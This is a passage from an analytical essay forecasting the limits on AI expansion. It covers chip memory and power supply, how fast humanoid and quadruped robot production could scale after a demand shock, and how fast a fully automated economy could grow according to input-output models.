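The table shows how many weeks it takes to make a chip in an existing factory. Building a new factory takes much longer.

Memory is probably the binding constraint in late 2026. Packaging capacity nearly doubled in 2025, and packaging's share of spending on chip components fell from 19% to 15% between early 2024 and late 2025, while memory's rose from 52% to 63%, according to Epoch AI. The shift in spending is only suggestive evidence, because newer chips also carry more memory. The H200, for example, has 76% more than the H100, according to Epoch AI.

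TechSpot's *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand* reports that most new memory factories will open in 2027 or 2028, and that analysts expect supply to meet only about 60% of demand for HBM at the end of 2027. Micron, one of the three main producers, expects memory shortages to worsen in 2027 and 2028. The chairman of SK Group, the parent of another main producer, SK Hynix, expects them to last until 2030. Producers benefit when customers fear a shortage and order early, so these forecasts deserve some caution, but the factories' opening dates are harder to exaggerate and also suggest that shortages will continue.

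Other suppliers can still grow quickly within these limits. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that shipments of Google's AI chips by its partner Broadcom rose about 65% in one quarter, to roughly 800,000 chips in the third quarter of 2026, and that their combined computing power doubled because the newer chips are faster. A ceiling based on the number of chips would not account for this increase in speed.

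### Electricity, buildings and money

Chips can't run without a building and a power supply. If the stock of chips grows 2.5-fold in 2027, it will rise from about 39 million to 98 million H100-equivalents. In January 2026 the stock needed a little over 10 gigawatts (about twice what New York City uses), or 0.67 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At that rate, the chips added in 2027 would need about 40 gigawatts, though newer chips may need less power for the same computing.

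One of the largest sites in operation, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has a capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI. The world would have to open about 35 sites of that size in one year. Even the fastest large projects take over a year, so most of these sites would already have to be under construction. Forecasters can check this because Epoch AI uses satellite images and permits to track 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power, as described in its *AI data centers*.

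The construction time of under two years may make electricity look like less of a constraint than it is. It comes from sites that developers chose partly because they could get power there, and it leaves out projects still waiting for a grid connection or stopped by local opposition. Power may already be the tightest constraint in some regions, while memory is the tightest worldwide. As the best sites fill up, power could become the global limit even if memory factories open on time.

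Money does not seem to be holding back construction yet. In August 2026, Campbell Hutcheson of Epoch AI concluded from a study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But in June, Epoch AI found that Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle were on course by the third quarter to invest more in total than their operations brought in. They would then have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares to keep expanding.

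The cost also grows quickly. Adding 59 million H100-equivalents would cost about $1.7 trillion at the price of Binder's server, or $2.9 trillion at New Carlisle's cost of $35 billion for about 700,000. Better chips will reduce this somewhat, but another year of 2.5-fold growth would still require well over twice as much money unless computing became much cheaper.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that computing can keep growing to the end of the decade, and lists a change in investor sentiment, tighter regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most likely reasons for a slowdown. Investors have to be repaid from the work AI does. Li and Bye calculate that the chips shipped through 2027 could earn $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year at current prices, even if only 20% of them serve customers. If revenue continued its recent fivefold growth, it would reach only about $1 trillion by then.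 If customers do not buy the remaining capacity, the price of AI work will have to fall or chips will sit idle, and either would discourage the investment needed to raise the ceiling in 2029 and 2030.

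## How fast could useful robots be built?

AI needs robots to do physical work, so the number of robots that factories can make limits how much of that work it can do. Forecasters can estimate this number in two ways. With the outside view, they assume that robot production would grow about as fast as comparable industries have in the past. With the inside view, they look for the factory capacity or part that would run out first. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, uses both.

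Their forecast is conditional on robots becoming able to do most manual work within a few years, so that demand is nearly unlimited and money is no longer scarce. It estimates how quickly production could then catch up with demand. This estimate corresponds to S for robots in the deployment formula.

### Production so far

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
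| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 98 months |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 42 months |

The figure for arms is probably a little low. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that more than 600,000 industrial robots were installed in 2025, 11% more than in 2024, and forecasts 806,000 installations in 2029.

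If humanoids kept doubling every six months, the world would have about 75 million in 2031. Denain and Rivière distrust this trend because it is much easier to go from a few hundred robots to a few thousand than from 500,000 to a million. Past sales are also a poor guide to sales of robots that do useful work, because most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing. Quadrupeds are a better guide because customers already use them for inspection and security. Chinese makers sell basic quadrupeds for about $1,600.

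Humanoid production has kept growing quickly in 2026. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* has the same starting figure as Denain and Rivière, so the firm's later counts can extend their series. In August, Counterpoint Research (2026) reported more than 22,000 shipments in the first half of the year. IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026), a Chinese press report on the firm's data, gives more than 16,000 for the third quarter and more than 38,000 for the first nine months. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the year's total will be about 54,000, or 3.4 times the 2025 figure, which implies a doubling time of just under seven months.

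Other counts differ a lot. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives 19,100 worldwide for the first half of 2026, while a Chinese industry group claims more than 40,000 from China alone. 廖 points out in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026) that the group has not disclosed how it counts shipments. Differences in what counts as a shipment probably explain little of the gap. Unitree, one of the largest makers, built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and booked 5,215 as sold, a spread of only 10%.

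Growth at individual companies is also less steady than growth in the industry's total. AGIBOT (2026), the largest maker, took about a year to go from 1,000 robots to 5,000, then three months to reach 10,000 in March 2026. By September it had built 20,000, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). The second 10,000 took five or six months, so monthly output barely rose from the preceding three months. Much of the industry's growth in the third quarter came from UBTECH, whose share of shipments rose from 4.4% to 19.8%, helped by a new line of lifelike robots for reception desks and exhibitions.

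Few of these robots do the kind of work in Denain and Rivière's scenario. In the first half of 2026, more than 60% were used for entertainment, research and producing training data, according to Counterpoint Research. Manufacturing took 13% and warehousing 5%, or about 4,000 robots in total, and IT之家 reports that both uses were still at the proof-of-concept stage in the third quarter. Epoch AI identifies the main obstacle as getting robots to cope with new objects and places. Few demonstrations show this, and most show a robot trained for particular tasks in a particular setting. Until robots can adapt in this way, the jump in demand that Denain and Rivière imagine is unlikely.

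### What sudden demand did to other industries

To see how a sudden jump in demand might affect production, Denain and Rivière collected cases in which war caused such a jump for a manufactured product. They compared how fast output grew each year before and after the jump.

| Case | Yearly growth factor before | Yearly growth factor after | After divided by before |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
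| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Small piloted (FPV) drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |

Denain and Rivière conclude from the cases they consider most comparable that a demand shock multiplies the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. For quadruped robots, output that doubles every 10 months grows by a factor of 2^(12/10), or about 2.3, in a year. A demand shock would raise that factor to between 3.2 and 5.1, shortening the doubling time to between about 5 and 7 months. The study rounds this to 5 to 8 months.

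Multiplying a growth factor by m adds ln m to the continuous growth rate, whatever that rate was before. A shock of this size therefore adds between 0.34 and 0.79 a year to every industry's growth rate. The doubling time for robotic arms would fall from eight years to between 10 and 20 months. The doubling time for quadrupeds would fall by only 30% to 50%, because that industry already grows fast. A fast-growing industry may not be able to add as much growth as a slow one. The best evidence that it can is American tank production, which was already more than doubling each year and still accelerated to 4.5-fold growth a year, well inside the range projected here for quadrupeds.

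The forecast depends heavily on the choice of cases. Rubber and drones both fall outside the range of 1.4 to 2.2. There are reasons to exclude them, since the rubber industry started from almost nothing and drone makers could begin in small workshops without factories. But if quadruped production started at 500,000 a year, three years of growth would bring it to 17 to 65 million at the ratios in the chosen range, about 10 million at the drone ratio, and about 600 million at the rubber ratio.

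It is also unclear whether wartime production overstates how fast robots could be built. Robots that could replace much of the world's manual labour would be worth far more than tanks or shells, so they would attract more capital and give firms stronger reasons to remove each bottleneck. But wartime governments could order whole industries to change what they made. Production also sped up in all six cases, so they provide little evidence of how often an industry fails to respond.

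To convert growth rates into numbers of robots, Denain and Rivière suppose that the shock comes at the end of 2027. They assume that by then humanoid output has reached 200,000 a year, with growth slowed to a doubling every nine months, and quadruped output has reached 500,000 a year. The humanoid assumption still looks reasonable. Humanoid shipments in the third quarter of 2026 ran at about 64,000 a year, and would reach 200,000 by the end of 2027 if they doubled every ten months. Three years of growth at the faster rates would then raise annual production to roughly 10 to 30 million humanoids and 15 to 60 million quadrupeds by the end of 2030.

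### Factories and parts

An inside-view estimate starts with the time needed to build new factories. Tesla's car plant in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is possible in China if cost is not a constraint, though 10 to 12 is usual. In most Western countries, a new plant takes more than two years, but converting a car factory takes about 6 to 10 months.

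Floor space should not be a serious obstacle. The American company Agility aims to make 10,000 humanoids a year at RoboFab, its 70,000-square-foot factory, which now makes 150 to 500. Denain and Rivière assume that it could reach 60% of that target. Car factories make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot each year, and RoboFab would then make a similar number of robots, about 0.09. At that density, making 10 million humanoids a year would take around 110 million square feet, which the study equates to 20 plants on the scale of Tesla's in Texas.

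Robot plants totaling 110 million square feet would need an estimated 40,000 people to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. The estimate for running them may be much too low. RoboFab, a robot factory, plans to employ 500 people, and at the same number of workers per square foot, the plants would need nearly 800,000. Large plants should need fewer people per robot, however. Most of the jobs require no advanced skills, so companies could train staff during construction.

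The supply of parts is a tighter limit. Denain and Rivière divided the world's output of each component by the number one robot needs. Suppliers already make enough cameras, batteries, bearings and wiring for any plausible number of humanoids, but some mechanical parts are much scarcer.

| Part | Humanoids a year that current world output could supply |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
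| Strain wave reducers | 1 million |
| Torque sensors | 1.25 million |
| High-resolution encoders, which measure a joint's position | 1.25 million |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million |
| Motion controllers | 3.75 million |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million |

A reducer is a set of gears that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement a joint needs. According to the study's parts list, each humanoid needs six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, so the supply of each type would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly 30 times the number made in 2025.

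This ceiling assumes that every reducer goes into a humanoid, but other machines need them too, including quadrupeds, which could use up the whole supply of planetary reducers at 750,000 a year. More dexterous robots would lower the ceiling further. Tesla's current humanoid has about 50 actuators (motorised joints) in each hand, and if other makers copied it, the number of reducers per robot could triple or more. Warehouses and light manufacturing may not need such hands, though, and better software has already let robots with simple grippers do precise work.

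Reducer makers can also expand. They work to tolerances of micrometres, not the nanometres needed for chips, and they don't need clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 on current plans. They think a 10- to 30-fold increase is plausible after a demand shock, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

That last estimate is the least well supported step in the inside view, because it relies mainly on an analogy with Chinese firms' expansion of solar panel and battery production. The wartime cases provide a rough check. If reducer output had already doubled when the shock came, it would have to grow 1.7- to 2.5-fold a year for three years. Makers of artillery shells managed the lower rate, and makers of fighter planes exceeded the higher one. Production of other parts would also have to expand. To build 5 to 10 million humanoids a year, robot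 makers would need at least four to eight times the estimated current output of torque sensors and encoders. The required increase may be smaller, because public data are scarce and the estimates of current output are probably too low.

### Production three years after a shock

Denain and Rivière combine these limits to estimate ranges for the yearly production rate at the end of 2030, again assuming a shock at the end of 2027.

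| Type | Outside view | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Very hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 10–30 million | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | above 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 15–60 million | 2–5 million | 8–20 million | above 20 million |
| Drones | 150–600 million | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

The ranges for humanoids are lower than the outside view mainly because factories take time to build. In the outside view, production accelerates from the first day, but companies would spend much of 2028 building plants, leaving only about two years of rapid growth. If humanoid output stayed at 200,000 a year throughout 2028 and then grew at the wartime rates, it would reach 2.5 to 6 million by the end of 2030. If it instead kept to its earlier trend during 2028, it would reach 6 to 15 million. The study's plausible range of 5 to 10 million lies between these cases,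 and the supply of reducers makes the upper end of the second case hard to reach.

Market researchers expect far fewer robots because they do not assume a shock. IDC (2026) forecasts just over 510,000 humanoid shipments in 2030. Morgan Stanley forecasts 446,000 from China, excluding robots that makers keep for their own use (article published by the Shanghai Stock Exchange, 2026). Such forecasts have recently been too low. Morgan Stanley raised its forecast for China's 2026 shipments from 28,000 to 50,000 (Liao, *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*, 2026). Still, about three times as many humanoids as these firms expect to be sold in 2030 would be clearly achievable, so without a shock, demand would probably limit how many are built.

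Even 10 million humanoids would do only a small share of the world's physical work. Epoch AI reports that today's robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people but could work 20 hours a day. A robot that did so every day would work about 3.7 times as many hours as a person who works 2,000 hours a year, and would therefore do the work of 0.4 to 1.2 people. Ten million robots would then do the work of 4 to 12 million people, while billions of people do physical work. Doubling the robots' speed would double this figure.

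### What the study leaves out

Denain and Rivière mostly leave out the contribution of robots to building more robots. Capable humanoids could build factories, make parts and generate training data, so this omission makes the estimates too low. The effect would be small at first, because a few hundred thousand robots add little to the world's industrial workforce, but it would grow after the first waves of production.

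These estimates also assume that ordinary engineers and managers run the expansion. Highly capable AI could redesign a robot to use fewer reducers, or find idle machine tools that could make reducers. This also pushes the true figure up, possibly from the first day.

*How quickly could robots scale up?* (Todd, 2025) is more optimistic. Todd thinks production could reach a billion humanoids a year within five years if manufacturers converted existing plants, mainly in the car industry, which already handles a comparable quantity of material. Growth at the top of the study's wartime range, about 5.5-fold a year, would also raise humanoid output from 200,000 a year to a billion after five years. The disagreement is about whether growth that fast can last. Car plants would provide buildings and workers quickly, but the robots would still need precision reducers.

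A commenter on the forum post *Once robots can do physical jobs* guesses that superintelligent AI could raise output to a billion robots a year in about one year, arguing that bottlenecks have not stopped the rocket company SpaceX from moving about five times as fast as its rival Blue Origin. But output would have to double every month to grow from 200,000 to a billion in a year, and even the fastest new factory in Denain and Rivière's study takes six months. Managing the work five times as well doesn't make monthly doubling plausible with present manufacturing methods.

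Trade barriers, however, could slow production. Chinese companies made more than 97% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode. In late July, the United States banned imports of some Chinese humanoids and quadrupeds and their parts, according to *Trung Quốc chiếm hơn 97% lượng robot hình người xuất xưởng* (2026), a report in the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô. If such bans spread, American buyers would depend on Western manufacturers, which are slower to build new factories, and the world could produce far fewer robots than its combined supply of parts allows.

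The date of the shock is also an assumption, and forecasters on Metaculus seem to expect a later one. In June 2026, the central estimate for *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* was August 2030, from only 19 forecasters. A robot might be worth buying in large numbers before it can do such fiddly work, but a shock at the end of 2027 looks early by this measure. Progress on price may be faster. In July 2026, forecasters on *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot* gave a 74% chance that a robot that learns new tasks from video and costs less than $20,000 would be available before 2030, up from 45% the previous October.

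In Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024), 23 forecasters estimated that 3.47 million humanoids would be sold for household tasks before 2031. If shipments rose steadily from 50,000 in 2026 to the roughly half million that market researchers expect in 2030, the total for all uses would be about 1.1 million. The Metaculus users must therefore expect much faster growth, perhaps because some think a demand shock is likely before 2031. If the shock came later, robot makers would start from a larger base and could build more in the following three years than the study estimates for the end of 2030.

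## How fast could a fully automated economy expand?

If machines could do all the work in mines, steel mills and factories, robots could build more robots, and this loop would soon matter more than the initial number of robots. New factories would no longer need new workers, so an economy could keep reinvesting its output in machines and raise the physical ceiling S year after year.

The speed of this loop depends on how much machinery it takes to make machinery. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output. This Von Neumann growth rate assumes fixed production methods, so better technology can raise it.

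### An economy with one product

Imagine an economy that makes a single product and uses it both as material and as machinery. It needs $1.20 of capital to produce $1 of output a year, and half of that output goes back in as materials. The other $0.50 can become new capital. About 7% of the capital wears out each year, so the growth rate is

g = 0.5/1.2 − 0.07 ≈ 0.35 a year.

The doubling time is 0.69/0.35, or two years.

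Wages don't appear in the sum because machines do all the work. In today's economy, a second factory is of little use without a second workforce. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives this as the main reason people consume about four-fifths of what they produce and use most of the rest to replace worn-out capital.

If the same machines ran twice as long each week, $0.60 of capital would be enough for $1 of output. Growth would rise to 0.76 a year, and the economy would double every 11 months. But if people consumed half of what remained after materials and replacement, the original growth rate would halve and the economy would take four years to double.

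Delays slow growth too. Suppose new capital takes a year to come into use. By then the economy is e^g times larger and needs that much more capital, but it has to make all of it out of this year's output. The growth rate must now satisfy

0.5 = 1.2 × (g + 0.07) × e^g,

which gives about 0.25 a year, or a doubling every 2.7 years. The faster an economy grows, the more a given delay costs it.

### From one product to 398 industries

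Real industries depend on one another. A steel mill needs ore, electricity and machinery, and the makers of machinery need steel. Input-output tables record how much each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed them in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used them to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950. Binder reports that the projection was accurate to within a couple of percentage points. This result is encouraging, but it comes from an economy in which people staffed every factory and growth was far slower than in the forecasts here.

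The American tables for 2017 cover 402 industries. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses the 398 that also appear in the tables as products, and adds government data on the equipment and buildings each industry holds. The condition for steady growth with nothing left for consumption is

x = Ax + Dx + gBx.

Here x is the list of every industry's output. A gives the materials that each industry uses per dollar of output, D the capital it must replace each year, and B the capital it needs to operate. With one product, A is 0.5, D is 1.2 × 0.07 = 0.084 and B is 1.2, and solving for g gives 0.35 again. With 398 industries, the Von Neumann rate is the single growth rate at which they can all expand together.

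In the same solution, machinery would rise from 1.1% of the economy's output to 17.1%, construction from 4.7% to 19.5%, and basic metals from 0.6% to 6.7%. Whether AI can replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters doesn't affect the growth rate, because the machine-building industries hardly depend on them.

The American rate is not unusual among rich countries. Damon Binder, who wrote the series, repeated the calculation for other rich countries using coarser tables of 45 sectors. Excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose data had problems, the rates ranged from 0.39 a year in Germany to 0.68 in France. The coarser tables gave 0.54 for the United States instead of 0.61, which suggests that grouping industries together lowers the result somewhat.

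### What each constraint costs

Binder first assumes that labour is free, then adds constraints one at a time. He does this for factories run as they are now and for factories at "emergency" utilisation, running day and night as in wartime, with realistic stops for maintenance.

| Constraints included | Growth a year, current utilisation | Doubling time in years | Growth a year, emergency utilisation | Doubling time in years |
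|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 1.1 | 0.85 | 0.8 |
| Plus the cost of robots and compute | 0.56 | 1.2 | 0.79 | 0.9 |
| Plus costlier mining and energy | 0.51 | 1.4 | 0.70 | 1.0 |
| Plus delays | 0.45 | 1.5 | 0.59 | 1.2 |
| Plus consumption | 0.23 | 3.0 | 0.32 | 2.2 |

The need for robots and compute slows growth only a little because Binder assumes they are cheap for the work they do. His $30,000 robot replaces about four full-time workers, several times as many as today's robots would, and he combines Carlsmith's estimate of the compute needed to match the brain with servers that always run at top speed. Binder also tests a case where robots and compute cost ten times as much, which roughly allows for slower robots and for servers used as lightly as OpenAI's. Growth at emergency utilisation then falls from 0.79 to 0.46 a year, before the other constraints are applied. AI that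 controls robots better than today's systems would recover some of the lost growth.

Metals would be a minor constraint on growth. Miners have used up the richest copper deposits, and the average copper content of ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5%. Supplying an economy five times as large would take about twice as much mining equipment per tonne of copper. But iron is abundant, aluminium can replace copper in most wiring, and mining is a small part of the economy. Binder estimates that poorer ores would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year.

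Oil is a more serious limit. Producers could recover about 1,500 billion more barrels. Doubling the world's stock of buildings and machines with today's methods would use 700 to 1,000 billion, and a fivefold increase would need 2,500 to 3,500 billion. As a commenter on the series pointed out, companies already make oil from coal and gas, so running out of oil would not by itself stop growth. Coal could last through many doublings, but burning that much would severely damage the climate.

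A fully automated economy would therefore probably have to run on electricity from sources other than fossil fuels, and the table may understate how much this would slow growth. Its third row doubles the capital required for mining and fuel extraction, which lowers growth from 0.79 to 0.70. When Binder models full electrification directly, using his projected 2030 costs, growth falls to 0.50 with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar power and four hours of battery storage. If delays then slowed the solar economy by the same proportion as in the table, it would grow about 0.38 a year and double every 1.8 years. Binder puts the doubling time without fossil fuels closer to two years than one, so his headline estimate of roughly yearly doubling applies to an economy that still burns them.

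Even the solar figure may be too high. It assumes four hours of battery storage, which cuts growth by a third from the 0.68 a year possible without storage. Another commenter objected that a reliable supply would need far more than four hours, and Binder agreed. These estimates also rest on appendices that he describes as less polished than the main text and written with heavy AI assistance.

The table assumes that capital is tied up for an average of six months before a building is usable and one month before equipment is. A building that takes a year to finish ties up its materials for only about six months on average, because some of them arrive near the end. If buildings took four years to finish, the average delay would be two years, and growth at emergency utilisation would fall from 0.79 to about 0.48 before any allowance for mining and energy. Construction delays alone would stretch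 the doubling time beyond two years only if they were much longer than those of most factories today.

### How much people would consume

Consumption slows growth more than anything else in the table. To estimate it, *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses a standard economic model in which people weigh consumption now against more of it later. The growth rate they would choose is

g = (ν − ρ) / η,

where ν is the Von Neumann rate and ρ is the rate at which people discount the future. The last term, η, measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them as they grow richer. The last row of the table corresponds to a ρ of about 0.10 a year and an η of about 1.5. With ν at 0.59, the formula gives 0.33, close to the 0.32 in the table.

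That result implies that people reinvest a little over half of what remains after replacing worn-out capital, far more than they do today. They might, because when capital can double in a year or two, anyone who waits to consume can have much more, and because countries and companies that consumed a lot would fall behind their rivals. If two countries of equal size could each grow at a rate of 0.80 a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would have about twice the second's output after two years.

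But nobody knows how much people would save in an economy like this. If η were 2, the economy would grow at about 0.25 a year and double every 2.8 years. A society that expected a catastrophe might prefer to consume even more. With the original η of 1.5, the same formula gives the solar economy a growth rate of 0.19 a year after delays, or a doubling every 3.7 years. That is still much faster than any large economy has grown for long.

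### Getting there from today's economy

The Von Neumann rate applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and services, and far too few machine tools. Shifting to the right mix takes time even if every worker can be replaced at once.

A simple model shows why. Suppose investors put a fraction f of today's yearly output Y into a new automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes and grows at the Von Neumann rate. Its capital K then grows according to

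dK/dt = νK + fY.

If the sector needs capital worth k years of today's output to match the existing economy, total output doubles after

T = (1/ν) × ln(1 + kν/f).

Suppose k is 3 and the growth rate, ν, is 0.59. If investors supply 13% of output, which Binder estimates is the share of American output now invested in physical capital, doubling takes 4.5 years. If they supply 0.1%, it takes 12.7 years. Making the investment 130 times smaller delays the doubling by only about eight years, because most of the growth comes from the sector's own output. The doubling time is more sensitive to the growth rate. If ν were 0.32, doubling would take 6.6 years with the larger investment and more than 21 years with the smaller.

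Binder also models the transition in more detail, with 71 industries that compete for the same machines and materials. A planner chooses how much to invest in each industry while keeping consumption at today's level. Machinery and metals grow quickly because the present economy makes far less of them than rapid growth needs. Energy output grows the slowest of the important sectors. Energy is already a large part of the economy, so the planner can't speed up its growth much by diverting resources to it, and power plants need a lot of capital.

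| Energy output, compared with today | Years with free labour, current utilisation | Years with robots and compute, current utilisation | Years with robots and compute, emergency utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice | 4.1 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| Four times | 5.8 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| Eight times | 7.2 | 7.7 | 4.9 |

These times leave out construction lags. With plausible lags and savings rates of 30% to 50%, energy output at emergency utilisation doubles in about four to five years. For example, at a 50% savings rate and a lag of half a year, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second another 2.3. If people kept consuming 80% of output, the first doubling would take almost six years even without lags. Saving more than about 70% hardly speeds up growth, because the industries that make capital goods can't absorb the money any faster.

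Tearing down shops and offices for their materials would speed up expansion by a few months at most. Most buildings are in use, and much of the capital that a growing economy doesn't need is housing, which is poorly suited to use as factories.

The model measures time from when full automation is possible and the planner begins to build. The transition could take longer if investors hesitate or the first automated construction projects go slowly. But companies will probably have built many robots and data centres before AI can do everything, which would give the transition a head start.

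For the first three or four years, then, factories and robot parts limit how much physical work can be done, and the Von Neumann rate is of little use for forecasting that limit. The two approaches agree fairly well over this period. The transition model has more than 20 million robots in use after about four years, while Denain and Rivière think factories could plausibly make 5 to 10 million humanoids a year three years after a surge in demand. The approaches diverge afterwards, when the automated economy starts to build its own mines, power plants and parts factories. By the eighth year, the model has hundreds of millions of robots.

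### Three stages of an industrial explosion

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar (2025), researchers at Forethought, describe a longer path in *The Industrial Explosion*. At first, AI directs human workers and raises physical output about tenfold. Robots then replace the workers, and the stock of robots doubles roughly every year. Later technology makes growth much faster. The Forethought podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?* (2026), with Davidson and the philosopher William MacAskill, describes this last stage as atomically precise manufacturing, in which machines would build things atom by atom. It includes an argument for doubling times of a week.

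The yearly doubling is the best supported of these claims because Binder gets a similar result from detailed industrial data. But both estimates assume that machines can do all the work, so their agreement is not evidence that machines will do so.

The tenfold increase is a judgement about what AI could achieve with humans doing the physical work, and it looks too high unless AI also brings new technology. Better management would help, but Binder cites American data in which a factory near the top of its industry produces only about 50% more than the average one from the same inputs. He thinks AI could close about a third of that gap. Running every factory continuously might double output, judging by his growth rates for current and continuous operation. Together these gains come to a factor of two or three, so most of a tenfold increase would have to come from new capital or new methods.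 New capital takes time to build, and in the transition model energy output needs more than five years to grow tenfold, even with emergency utilisation, full automation and no construction lags.

Weekly doubling of the economy is conjecture. No input-output table includes an industry that builds with single atoms, and nobody has shown that machines working this way could make steel beams, chips and power lines. The fastest algae double every couple of hours, which provides some support, but they can't supply most of what an industrial economy needs.

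### How much faster new methods could be

Holding technology fixed probably makes the Von Neumann rate too low in the long run. Factories without people wouldn't need offices, driver's cabs or payroll departments. They could also use cheaper machines that wear out sooner, because a machine built to last 30 years is a poor investment in an economy that doubles every year. Older methods might also become attractive again. Since 1947, American manufacturers have increasingly replaced workers with machinery, and the Von Neumann rate has more than halved. With cheap robot labour, a steel mill that used more labour and less capital could be the better design. Binder estimates that such changes would raise the rate to between 1 and 2 a year, which means doubling every four to eight months. The upper end depends on untested assumptions about how cheaply manufacturers could build machines, and about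 which old methods would still make a product that modern factories could use.

Energy sets a separate limit on growth. If a power source takes T years to generate the energy needed to build it, an economy that relies on it cannot grow faster than 1/T a year. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that electricity from today's solar panels takes 1.6 years to make up for everything needed to expand its supply, including energy, materials and machinery. That caps growth at 0.64 a year. Including other industries lowers the cap to 0.48, even when the estimate leaves out offices and other facilities for human workers.

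Much of the material in a solar panel is there to help it last 25 years outdoors. Binder therefore designed a much lighter system with storage, 1,000 kilometres of power lines, and panels that last one year. In about ten days, it would generate as much energy as its materials took to produce. After he added the energy needed to build the factories and the delays in making parts, the shortest doubling time was about 16 days. The design relies on perovskite tandem cells, which no company yet makes on a large scale. The 16-day figure is also a limit for energy alone. Robots and computer chips have longer and more complicated supply chains, so they could easily be slower.

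Such growth would also run out of land in less than five months. Covering all the world's land with these panels would supply about 6,000 terawatts, compared with the 18 terawatts the world uses now, which allows a little over eight doublings at 16 days each. Known reserves of iodine and caesium would run short after two or three doublings, although seawater contains more iodine and other cell designs might not need caesium. The design shows that energy doesn't rule out doubling within weeks for a short time, but it is not a forecast of the economy's growth rate. Epoch AI's *The Missing Half of AI Futurism Debates* calls for more engineering studies of this kind that vary their assumptions about AI. Binder's was the only public example Epoch AI could think of.

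### How well the assumptions hold

Full automation is the assumption that matters most. Binder thinks economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that AI will not be able to do all the work. If one task in 20 still needed people, he argues, workers released from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of labour. This is right only if those workers can learn the remaining task and live where it needs doing. A shortage of skilled electricians, for example, could slow construction long before the whole workforce had retrained, so partial automation needs its own model.

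Assuming a planner is a less serious weakness than it may seem. Real investors don't coordinate, and fear of weak demand can hold them back. But if a robot pays for itself within months, many of them will want to build robot factories anyway. The equation for the automated sector also suggests that hesitation would mostly delay growth. The economy would stay near its present pace only if investment remained low for a long time, or if consumption was high once the sector had grown.

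An economy that doubled every month would need buyers for its output, and one commenter asked who would buy a car every other day. In the early years the buyers would mostly be other factories, because most of the output would be machinery. People would also want much more than they have now. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or over three doublings. After that, weak demand might well slow growth unless governments built weapons or started other vast projects. People who lose their wages might also be unable to afford the new goods, in which case growth would depend on what the owners of the machines wanted.

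The input-output tables can also hide a shortage of a particular machine, because they describe the average factory in each industry and treat a dollar of its product as much the same as any other dollar. One commenter expects computer chips to be the bottleneck, though perhaps only after several doublings. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, even on pessimistic assumptions about cost, but he conceded that a larger sector could hide a bottleneck. An input that makes up a small share of cost can still limit growth if extra money can't make its production grow faster, as with memory for AI chips now.

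Binder also leaves out time spent on waiting lists for equipment such as turbines and transformers, on the grounds that it isn't part of the time needed to build them. This makes sense for an economy that has been growing steadily for years. But during the transition, everyone would want the same equipment at once, so the queues could make the first doubling take considerably longer.

The model does not include land or local opposition. A summary by Forethought presents yearly doubling as possible even under heavy regulation, but none of the growth rates above accounts for limits on where companies may build or laws that forbid some of the work. Longer construction lags can represent slow permits, but not a region that refuses to allow any new mines or power lines.

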